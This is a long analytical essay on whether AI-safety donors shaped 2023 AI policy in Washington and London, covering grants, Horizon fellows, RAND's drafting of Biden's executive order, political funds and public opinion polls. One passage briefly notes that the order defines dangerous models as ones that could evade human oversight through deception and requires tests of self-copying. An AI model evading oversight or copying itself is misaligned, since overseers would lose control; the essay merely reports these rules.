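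A few large grants made by 2023 give a partial picture. Open Philanthropy gave roughly $100 million to the think tank at Georgetown for policy research and $30 million to OpenAI. It also gave roughly $25 million to Redwood Research, a laboratory that tests safety methods, mostly for technical work. The manor house near Oxford fits best under movement building. Grants plainly for public campaigning, such as the $500,000 for Tristan Harris's organisation, were small by comparison. Most of the traceable money went to researchers, analysts and an AI company, so a total that includes the $30 million for OpenAI is a poor measure of what donors spent on frightening people. Critics could still object to the research funding, since officials ask researchers for advice more often than they ask campaigners.

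Annual figures for a single recipient can mislead too. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood reported about $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept operating and spent $2.9 million in 2024, mostly from money it already had. Some of the alarm also came from outside the donors' network. Weiss-Blatt's list of extreme proposals from 2024 includes a plan by the company Gladstone AI that could send people to prison for releasing certain models. Her endnote mentions that the US government paid for the plan through a $250,000 contract.

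Weiss-Blatt's first article on the half a billion dollars also cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said the money could have saved 100,000 lives if donors had spent it on malaria. This complaint is strongest if the grants achieved nothing, but the money claim requires that they changed two governments' policy. A critic can combine the two by saying the policy change was worthless, but that depends on the error claim, which grant totals can't establish.

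### One large donor

The small number of donors supports the critics' case better than the amount they gave. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies 30% to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding. Longterm Wiki puts Coefficient Giving's share of external funding at about 60%. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety project that failed to get a $1 million grant, wrote in 2026 that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". A researcher in that position has a reason to avoid conclusions the funder would dislike, even if nobody at the foundation asks for a particular result.

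The donors also have close ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large investment round, worth $124 million, in 2021. Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there had influenced any grants. Its more useful example is SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety and whose main funder is Tallinn. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, which could look like favoritism, but it has lowered the company's score three times.

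These ties give reason to suspect that funded groups might be too gentle with Anthropic. They are weaker evidence that the groups exaggerate the danger, since an investor in an AI company would not obviously gain from persuading the public that the company's products could cause extinction. The problem of dependence may grow. TNW pointed out in 2026 that new money for the field would come from "the same handful of companies", through their founders, employees or corporate budgets. METR, which tests unreleased models, has tried to avoid depending on a single donor, but it still needs the companies' permission to test.

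### The groups behind the two letters

Weiss-Blatt's later figures overturn her early claim that Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds. In her 2024 endnote, she describes the institute as a $674 million organisation rather than a $2.4 million one, with about 99% of the larger sum coming from the Shiba Inu gift. Musk was important in the institute's early years and gave $10 million for research in 2015. But by the time he signed the pause letter, the institute could easily have managed without his money, which removes most of the support for the theory that he paid for the letter to hold back his competitors.

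The gift also fits badly with the idea of a long-planned campaign. The makers of Shiba Inu sent Buterin an enormous number of tokens unasked, apparently for publicity, and he gave many of them away, including a large donation to Covid relief in India. Still, the windfall left the institute rich enough to hire lobbyists and publish whatever it liked for years, and outsiders had little say in how it used the money.

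The sources disagree about how much of the Center for AI Safety's money came from Open Philanthropy. Weiss-Blatt puts the share at over 90% of its funds, while *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts it at nearly half of its operating revenue between 2022 and 2023. Both could be right if they cover different periods or define income differently. Bankman-Fried's money may explain part of the gap, since lawyers for the bankrupt FTX went to court in October 2023 for records of $6.5 million that the center had received in 2022. On either estimate, the center would have been much smaller without Open Philanthropy.

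Publishing a 22-word statement costs almost nothing, and publishing a letter on a website costs little more. The donors' money had gone to the staff who organised the statement and the letter.

### The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion

The largest figure in circulation is the least informative. The Bull Moose Project reported that a network around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges, according to a New York Post summary quoted by Pixel Envy. The $5.9 billion can't all be spending on AI risk, because Coefficient Giving's grants for every cause come to a little over $4 billion by Longterm Wiki's count. It almost certainly includes malaria nets, farm animal welfare and other causes that the same donors support.

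The report's $611 million for candidates, AI safety organisations and political groups that need not name their donors is more relevant, but it combines gifts to politicians with gifts to researchers. The Post emphasised that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. That has little bearing on AI, since Moskovitz was already giving millions to Democrats in 2016 to defeat Trump.

The $37.8 billion matches an estimate in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* of what Anthropic's seven co-founders would give away if they kept their January 2026 promise to donate 80% of their wealth. They named no recipients, and the estimate depends on the value of shares that were worth a small fraction as much in 2023. The newsletter also describes the $336 million inconsistently, first as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and later as its spending on all causes since 2011. It then calls the founders'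 pledge roughly seven times as large, but $37.8 billion is more than 110 times $336 million.

### What the technology industry spent

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2022. Together they spent about $957 million on lobbying that year, almost twice what Weiss-Blatt said donors had given in a decade. But that total covers all their lobbying, including on taxes and drug prices, because American disclosure forms don't require organisations to break down their spending by subject.

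Meta spent about $19 million on federal lobbying in 2023, again on all subjects, while OpenAI reported $260,000 and Anthropic $280,000. Critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic more often than any other company of using fear to obtain regulation, but the two had hardly begun to hire lobbyists. The small sums don't show that OpenAI lacked influence, since Altman could get a meeting with almost any politician without a lobbyist. Lobbying and philanthropy also can't be compared dollar for dollar, because lobbyists are hired to influence officials, while a philanthropic grant may go to a doctoral student who studies neural networks and may never meet an official.

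Andreessen Horowitz became a major political donor only after the 2023 turn. In December 2023, six weeks after Biden signed his executive order, Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would start supporting candidates who shared its views on technology. Much of its money in the 2024 election went to Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, so counting that money as AI spending would repeat the Bull Moose Project's mistake. The large political funds devoted to AI came later.

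| Group | Position | Headline sum | What the sum means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Opposes strict AI laws | Over $140 million | Contributions and commitments |
| Innovation Council Action | Supports the industry and Republicans | Over $100 million | A spending plan for the 2026 elections |
| Public First Action | Supports AI safety rules | $80 million | Money its organisers say they have raised |

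The figure for Leading the Future comes from *The Influence Machine*, another article in Inside the Black Box. The fund has spent much less. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found from its filings that it had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026 and that it and its affiliates had just over $20 million in cash. The fund reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Some of the difference may have gone to its nonprofit, Build American AI, and some of the commitments were never paid. Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, which is linked to Coefficient Giving through its owner, the Tarbell Center, but anyone can check the filings.

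Leading the Future has also had trouble turning money into policy. It spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, in a race for Congress. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The fund even gave $200,000 in support to a congressman who was co-sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act. This record should make people less willing to assume that donors bought the policies of 2023 just because they had hundreds of millions of dollars.

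Sacks's own part is less clear. The Philadelphia Inquirer credited him with starting a political fund, which may be Innovation Council Action. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes that group only as "blessed by" him, and Taylor Budowich, a former Trump aide, leads it. Its $100 million was a plan when the group announced itself, so it belongs with Coefficient Giving's forecast for 2026, not with actual spending.

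By 2026 the supporters of regulation had comparable political funds. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had added nothing to its original $20 million. The group doesn't have to say who gave the rest of the $80 million. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that this makes it less open than Leading the Future, whose super PAC names all its donors. Build American AI almost certainly has undisclosed donors too, so anyone who thinks hidden money discredits an argument would have to distrust both sides' advertisements.

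### Who amplified the attacks on safety advocates

The closest counterpart to Weiss-Blatt's map from the opposite side is Johnston (2026), *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, which appeared that September. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, announced his resignation in a series of posts that drew 173 million views, and Amodei called for a slowdown the same month. Attacks on people who warn about AI then multiplied. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and arguing that existing liability law was enough.

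The most active accounts included those of people connected to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House. Johnston concluded that the charge of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies and publishes his articles through Model Republic, so he is a party to the dispute.

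Johnston's evidence has the same weakness as the map of EA grantees. He looked for accounts that were promoting these arguments, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from people with ties to the industry. People reacting separately to the same news would also produce a sudden rise in posts after a famous resignation. He acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and that a few were left-wing writers who see fear of AI as company hype.

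Evidence of payment for particular messages is stronger. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell reported in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to share articles favourable to the AI industry, some of them attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them. One described itself as an advertisement and named Build American AI, and other campaigns had links to Innovation Council Action. The single disclosed advertisement doesn't prove who paid for the other posts, but it connects a funder to a specific message, which a list of grants or a count of similar posts can't do.

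These campaigns had been running for a little over a year, whereas Andreessen and Weiss-Blatt were already attacking the alarm about AI risk in the first half of 2023. The industry's political money has helped spread their story since 2025, but it can't be the story's source.

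## What the funded advisers did in Washington and London

The best evidence for the money claim is Politico's reporting from autumn 2023, which examined what grant recipients did once they reached officials, something grant totals can't show. On 13 October, seventeen days before Biden signed his executive order, Brendan Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It described advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid. In December, Politico reported that one of those think tanks had helped write the order. Politico also reported on the advisers around Rishi Sunak.

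There is strong evidence that the funded advisers had access to officials in 2023, fairly good evidence that they drafted text for them, and weak evidence that they helped decide what the governments did.

### Horizon's fellows

The salaries passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped create in 2022 with nearly $3 million. Bordelon counted more than a dozen fellows. Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Photographs from the first AI Insight Forum, which was closed to the press,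 show at least two fellows attending.

Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, described its fellowship programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then they and the host offices choose one another, and Horizon pays them for a year or two. Most earned $105,000 a year, far less than an AI company would have paid. Zwetsloot said Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. One early fellow had helped run the government's free Covid test programme.

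Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not say how much of its money still came from there. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as a separate nonprofit. Horizon also had other donors, including a Lonsdale family fund.

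Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. People can be interested in a risk and think it small, and some fellows have since published criticism of the apocalyptic arguments. Still, the document suggests that the donor hoped for applicants who shared its interest in these risks.

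The senators' offices mostly played down the fellows' role. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's spokesperson said his fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom it had since hired, worked largely on a law about computer chips and science. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, only that the senator made his own decisions. Rounds's staff did not reply. But Open Philanthropy had written on its website that fellows would be "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress, and it would be odd for an office to take on an expert and ignore the advice.

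A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still thought Horizon's arrangement was improper. He thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that its backers could profit from. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the House's ethics office, objected to the lack of disclosure. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that looked independent.

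Skaggs's comparison is a good one, because people could object to such experts without proving that they changed a vote. The ethics complaint can therefore succeed even if the money claim fails.

### RAND and Georgetown

Think tanks received much more. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. It had given Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before the center launched in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Jason Matheny founded CSET, worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House and then became head of RAND. In September 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

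Spokespeople for both institutions denied that the money affected their findings. RAND's spokesperson said that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and that it had checked Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts of interest. CSET's spokesperson said that it had complete discretion over its research and that some of its staff focused on present harms.

Bordelon reported on an email that Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, sent on 19 April 2023. Alstott attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said that he wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished.

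Alstott sent the email in the month when RAND received the first $5.5 million, but the grant may not have given him the idea. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) had told a Senate committee on 8 March that the government should consider a regulatory framework for AI, track where powerful computing hardware goes, and spend more on biodefence. This was before either grant and six days before GPT-4 came out. Matheny had run CSET with Open Philanthropy's money, so his views were hardly formed outside its network. But both men had also held senior government posts, Matheny as director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, and officials would probably have spoken to them without a grant.

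Congress heard from the network often. *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists Alstott and the head of CSET as two of the three witnesses on 19 September. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican on the panel, said that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Critics had access too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who calls talk of AI catastrophe "speculative science fiction", had testified beside Matheny in March (*Senate Hearing 118-25*, 2023). Deborah Raji complained that people like him had far less money and organisation behind them.

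### Who drafted the reporting rule

Politico's December report comes closest to proving that a funded group wrote government policy. Ted Cruz summarised it in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September. According to his summary, Alstott and colleagues at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order, on safety and security. Matheny had told a staff meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" a major executive action due the next week. RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The organisation later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role", though its researchers had given technical advice on request. These statements can all be true if officials asked for help and received several pages of usable text.

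Cruz went further and wrote that the order contains all six recommendations Alstott made to the Senate in September. Readers can check this claim against two public texts, Alstott's testimony in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) and the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

| Alstott's proposal, 19 September | Biden's order, 30 October |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check customers who may be training powerful AI | Owners report where the clusters are and how much computing power they have. The Commerce Department proposes rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models |
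| Developers protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations from theft | Developers above the same threshold tell the government how they protect them |
| Independent assessors review these models before training and release, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers hand over the results of their own safety tests |
| Companies get a "safe harbor" in which to share safety problems | The section on safety creates an advisory board but no safe harbor |
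| Companies that make synthetic DNA must check their customers | Officials write a framework that encourages such checks |
| The same companies must screen orders for dangerous sequences | Researchers with federal funding must buy from companies that follow the framework |

The order resembles the list too closely for that to be an accident, and not every adviser would have suggested the combination of computing clusters, model security and DNA orders. But Cruz overstates the match. The order weakens almost every item, usually by replacing a requirement to do something with a requirement to report it. It leaves out independent review before release, the item closest to a licence, and asks the Department of Homeland Security only for recommendations on the subject.

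The threshold of 10^26 operations did not originate with Alstott's testimony either. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from July 2023, had already used it as an example of a simple way to identify potentially dangerous models. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write that paper, along with researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy funds. The number therefore came from a small circle of company employees and donor-supported researchers, and the critics' case depends little on which of them passed it to the White House.

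Biden's threshold was lenient, though. The limits that Weiss-Blatt collected from campaigners ran from 10^23 to 10^25, so the highest was a tenth of his. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, an official said at a briefing that the White House had set the threshold to exclude existing models and cover the next generation. Training GPT-3 had used about 1/318 as much computation as the threshold.

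Critics still objected to the number. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* includes remarks by Ben Horowitz, who asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model that size. Under the order, the model's developer would have had to file a report. The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a better objection, that there was "no clear scientific support" for using computation as a measure of risk. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought that officials had adopted the measure in good faith but that smaller models were already making it obsolete.

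### The rest of the order

By the end of 2023 *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article on the culture clash over AI, described effective altruists as "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached the technology. The White House's executive order on AI was not mostly about catastrophe, though an order written under such domination should have been. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counted 150 separate requirements in the order. It put 23 of these, or 15%, in a group covering safety standards, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Nearly as many, 21, were about hiring people who understand AI into the government.

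Even 15% overstates the share about existential risk, since the group includes items like a Treasury report on cybersecurity in banks. The order's opening section lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weak competition and threats to national security, but does not mention extinction. Loss of control appears in the details, where the definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation", and companies had to report tests of whether a model could copy itself.

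Counting requirements also understates the network's contribution, because it gives a hiring plan the same weight as a legal duty. The contribution was a small part of the order's text, but it included the reporting rule, which had the most force for AI companies. Biden based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, because Congress had passed nothing more suitable. By late January 2024 the Commerce Department was using it to require safety test results, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024).

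The AI risk agenda did not displace its critics' concerns. Venkatasubramanian feared that Open Philanthropy's influence would steer Congress away from the harms of existing systems, but the order told agencies to build on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which he had helped write. Civil rights was one of the largest categories in the Stanford count. Some of Stanford's technology ethics fellows had also helped develop the order, according to Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023).

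### Who made the decisions

Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had assigned Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, to develop an AI strategy. Neither Reed nor Zients was a fellow or a grantee. Biden's interest grew after aides showed him ChatGPT writing lyrics in the style of Bruce Springsteen, KTVZ reported, and he told them AI should be a top priority. He discussed AI with his cabinet and science advisers, and went through the final text with his aides in a meeting that ran 70 minutes instead of 30, according to Fortune (2023). Reed said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The Commerce and Homeland Security departments led the work on national security, according to ABC News, and Barack Obama also advised.

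A donor-funded group did reach this level at least once. In the spring of 2023, Reed received Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology at the White House, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*. Harris's organisation took $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute. By that account, Reed was already starting to think that people were not alarmed enough, so the visit may have strengthened that view.

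Ben Buchanan's role suggests that the network had influence as well as access. Matheny recruited him from CSET to the White House, where he helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government repaid it each month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

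His career shows that a donor-funded think tank could supply someone who helped make policy, and did so before ChatGPT existed. But the chip controls were aimed at China and had support from people who had never heard of effective altruism. The newspaper conceded that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

### Licences and laws that failed

Licensing is the best test of the network's power in 2023, because so many of its members wanted it. Muehlhauser had proposed it, Alstott had circulated a plan for it, and Matheny had recommended it to the House Science Committee. Paul Scharre, whose think tank had received an Open Philanthropy grant for his work, also supported it. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in their legislative framework. Congress never enacted it, and passed no law on the most advanced models that year.

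By the end of 2023, members and staff of the House Science Committee were questioning a plan for the federal standards institute to work with RAND on AI safety, even though the committee had a Horizon fellow. They objected partly because of RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy. The institute replied that it had made no decision and was considering an open competition, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

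California's SB 1047 came closer. The bill used the 10^26 threshold. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for it, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, which is a sign of influence, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

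The calls for licensing failed, but they may have made reporting, the weakest form of oversight on Alstott's list, look moderate to the White House. This influence is plausible, but it is far from a takeover, and a later president cancelled the reporting requirement by signing an order.

### Sunak's advisers

The critics have a better case in Britain, because a small team ran its policy and the government held a summit on AI safety. Bordelon wrote that researchers affiliated with EA "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) gave the example of Paul Christiano, an adviser to the government's taskforce who had worked at OpenAI. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its head, Holden Karnofsky. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center,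 was a technical partner for the summit. The science department did not respond when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

These are close ties, and a department that invites someone who has them to advise on testing OpenAI's models should answer that question. But ministers announced the advisory board on 7 September 2023. They had announced the summit and started to describe the taskforce as a safety body in June, so the board can't explain those decisions. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, among the board's other members.

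The people closest to the decisions had different backgrounds. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the work on the summit and on setting up the AI Safety Institute. He had previously advised on education and founded a start-up, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Matt Clifford, an investor, was Sunak's representative for the summit. He had arranged for Sunak to meet Sam Altman before Sunak became prime minister. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a campaigners' dossier, objected that two founders of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017. Clifford has since joined Anthropic, as openDemocracy reported.

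This suggests that AI companies had excellent access to Downing Street. It supports the claim about interests more than the claim about money, because Clifford's connections came from business rather than philanthropy. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, was also an investor.

The donors' network probably mattered most in the taskforce's next stage, when it needed people who could test models for dangerous abilities. Many of those people had worked for groups that Open Philanthropy funded. In its first report, the taskforce said a neutral third party should do such tests, because otherwise companies would be judging the safety of their own models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce the same day. By early 2024 it had become the AI Safety Institute and was testing models before their release.

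The summit produced the Bletchley declaration and an international review of the science, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The institute had no legal power over companies, and Sunak said before the summit that he would not rush to regulate. The institute gave the government a laboratory for studying extreme risks, but anyone who wanted binding rules would have been disappointed.

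### Other people's fellows

Congress has long relied on outsiders to pay for its technical staff. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed six AI fellows in the Senate with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists the offices, including those of Heinrich and Rounds. These senators, two of Schumer's three partners, each had one fellow whose salary came from Open Philanthropy and another whose programme was supported by AI companies. It would therefore be hard to attribute any change in their views on AI to one fellow or the other.

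TechCongress, a nonprofit that also pays for technologists in Congress, reported in *Where They're Serving* that it placed 15 in 2026. It has advertised an AI safety fellowship with a stipend of $190,000, far more than Horizon paid in 2023.

*Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) drew on earlier Politico reporting that Eric Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid staff of the White House science office, including its chief of staff. Schmidt was also a large investor in AI companies. Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook".

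These comparisons make Horizon look ordinary, but that is a weaker defence than its supporters think. Stretton's rule would also forbid the AAAS fellows, and perhaps it should. Unlike the older programmes, Horizon also had one dominant donor with an unusually definite view of which risk mattered most. The comparisons do undermine the idea that paying for staff was a secret technique that explains why this cause succeeded when others did not. Both Horizon's defenders and its critics told Bordelon that the underlying problem was Congress's shortage of technical experts.

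### What the missing records would show

The best evidence about the order would be RAND's dated drafts, compared with the White House's versions from before and after it received them. If officials had no plan for a reporting rule until RAND proposed one, and nobody else was suggesting it, the money claim would be well supported for that part of the order. It would be much weaker if officials had already chosen the rule and asked RAND to supply the wording. An options memo for Reed or Biden would also help, because it would show which alternatives they rejected and whose advice they cited.

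Cruz asked RAND to explain its role, name the staff who had worked on the order and provide a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Meetings would show access, which few people doubt, but showing that Open Philanthropy directed the advice would require a grant agreement or a message in which it asked for a particular result.

For a Senate fellow, the equivalent would be a memo followed by a change in the senator's position, or a draft bill with the fellow's edits. The Washington Examiner asked the office of Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill on chip exports in 2025, whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The office did not respond. In London, the advice that ministers received between April and June 2023 would show who first suggested turning a taskforce meant to build British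 AI into one that tests AI built by others.

Much of the record will stay closed for some time. American freedom of information law does not cover Congress, and the public cannot request the records of Biden's White House staff until January 2030. RAND, however, could publish its own drafts at any time.

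## Did donors create the public's fear?

In November 2025, David Sacks wrote that donors had turned ordinary Americans against AI. His evidence, as Roytburg reported, was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He blamed the gap on "propaganda money". According to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026), he repeated these figures in January in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce.

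If Sacks is right, donors could have influenced governments by frightening voters, who then pushed for action, as well as by funding fellows and think tanks.

### A gap older than ChatGPT

Fortune traced the figures to a 2025 report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Stanford had taken them from an Ipsos poll in the spring of 2024, which asked people in 32 countries whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". The statement doesn't mention extinction, safety or regulation. Someone who hates customer service chatbots could disagree with it without having heard of existential risk.

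Ipsos had put the same statement to people in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 78% agreed in China and 35% in the United States. The gap was 43 points before the alarm of 2023 and 44 points after it, and Americans became slightly more favourable over that period. Donors had spent money on AI risk before 2021, but mostly on researchers and think tanks that few voters had heard of.

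The Chinese figure comes from an online sample that Ipsos warns is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The Chinese government also promotes AI as a national project and controls the press that might report on AI's failures. But censorship can't fully explain the figure, because 80% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais gave the same answer in 2024.

People's economic expectations may matter more. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, a summary of its 2025 survey, found that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks". Middle-aged people in China have seen incomes multiply as new technology arrived, while few Americans of the same age have. Trust in government also differs between countries. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest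 share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. People who expect nobody to restrain harmful uses of AI have good reason to see more drawbacks in it.

These explanations overlap, and comparing two countries can't separate them. It can't single out the donors either.

### Worried countries with few grants

Comparing many countries is a better test. The donors' grants for AI risk went overwhelmingly to organisations in the United States and Britain, so if the money explains the fear, people in those two countries should be more afraid than people elsewhere.

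The United States does rank near the top. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that about half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. But Italy, Greece and Brazil received very little of the donors' money. Only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, though they too could read about the two open letters of 2023. That weakens a reply Sacks could make, that American alarm spread abroad because newspapers everywhere reported the letters.

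Britain poses another problem for Sacks's account. It hosted the Bletchley summit and had the largest group of donor-funded researchers outside the United States. Yet the share of Britons who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by five points between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The equivalent share rose by ten points in France and twelve in Germany.

Attitudes toward AI tend to vary by region. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI on average, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. Gallup's survey of 37 countries also found Western countries very worried, although optimism outweighed concern overall, according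 to *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) adds that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

It may not be much of a paradox, since rich countries have more of the office jobs that language models can do, and people who use the models every day can see this. But South Korea shows that wealth doesn't explain everything. The much poorer Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions, about job losses, driverless cars and robot surgeons, in a 2024 survey of 29 countries. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, calculated that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in people's answers. The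 rest was disagreement among people in the same country. Those questions weren't about extinction, but the result is a reason not to explain too much with national averages.

### American opinion before and after 2023

Pew has asked Americans nearly the same question every year since 2021: whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the full series.

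| Feeling about AI | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Mainly excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

In 2021 Pew defined AI for its respondents and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs", so it is safer to measure the change from 2022. Almost all of the change since then happened between December 2022 and the start of August 2023. This timing is the best evidence for Sacks, because campaigners published the pause letter and the statement on extinction during those months, and donors had paid the staff who organised both. But in the same months millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI. Pew's question can't separate the effects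 of these events.

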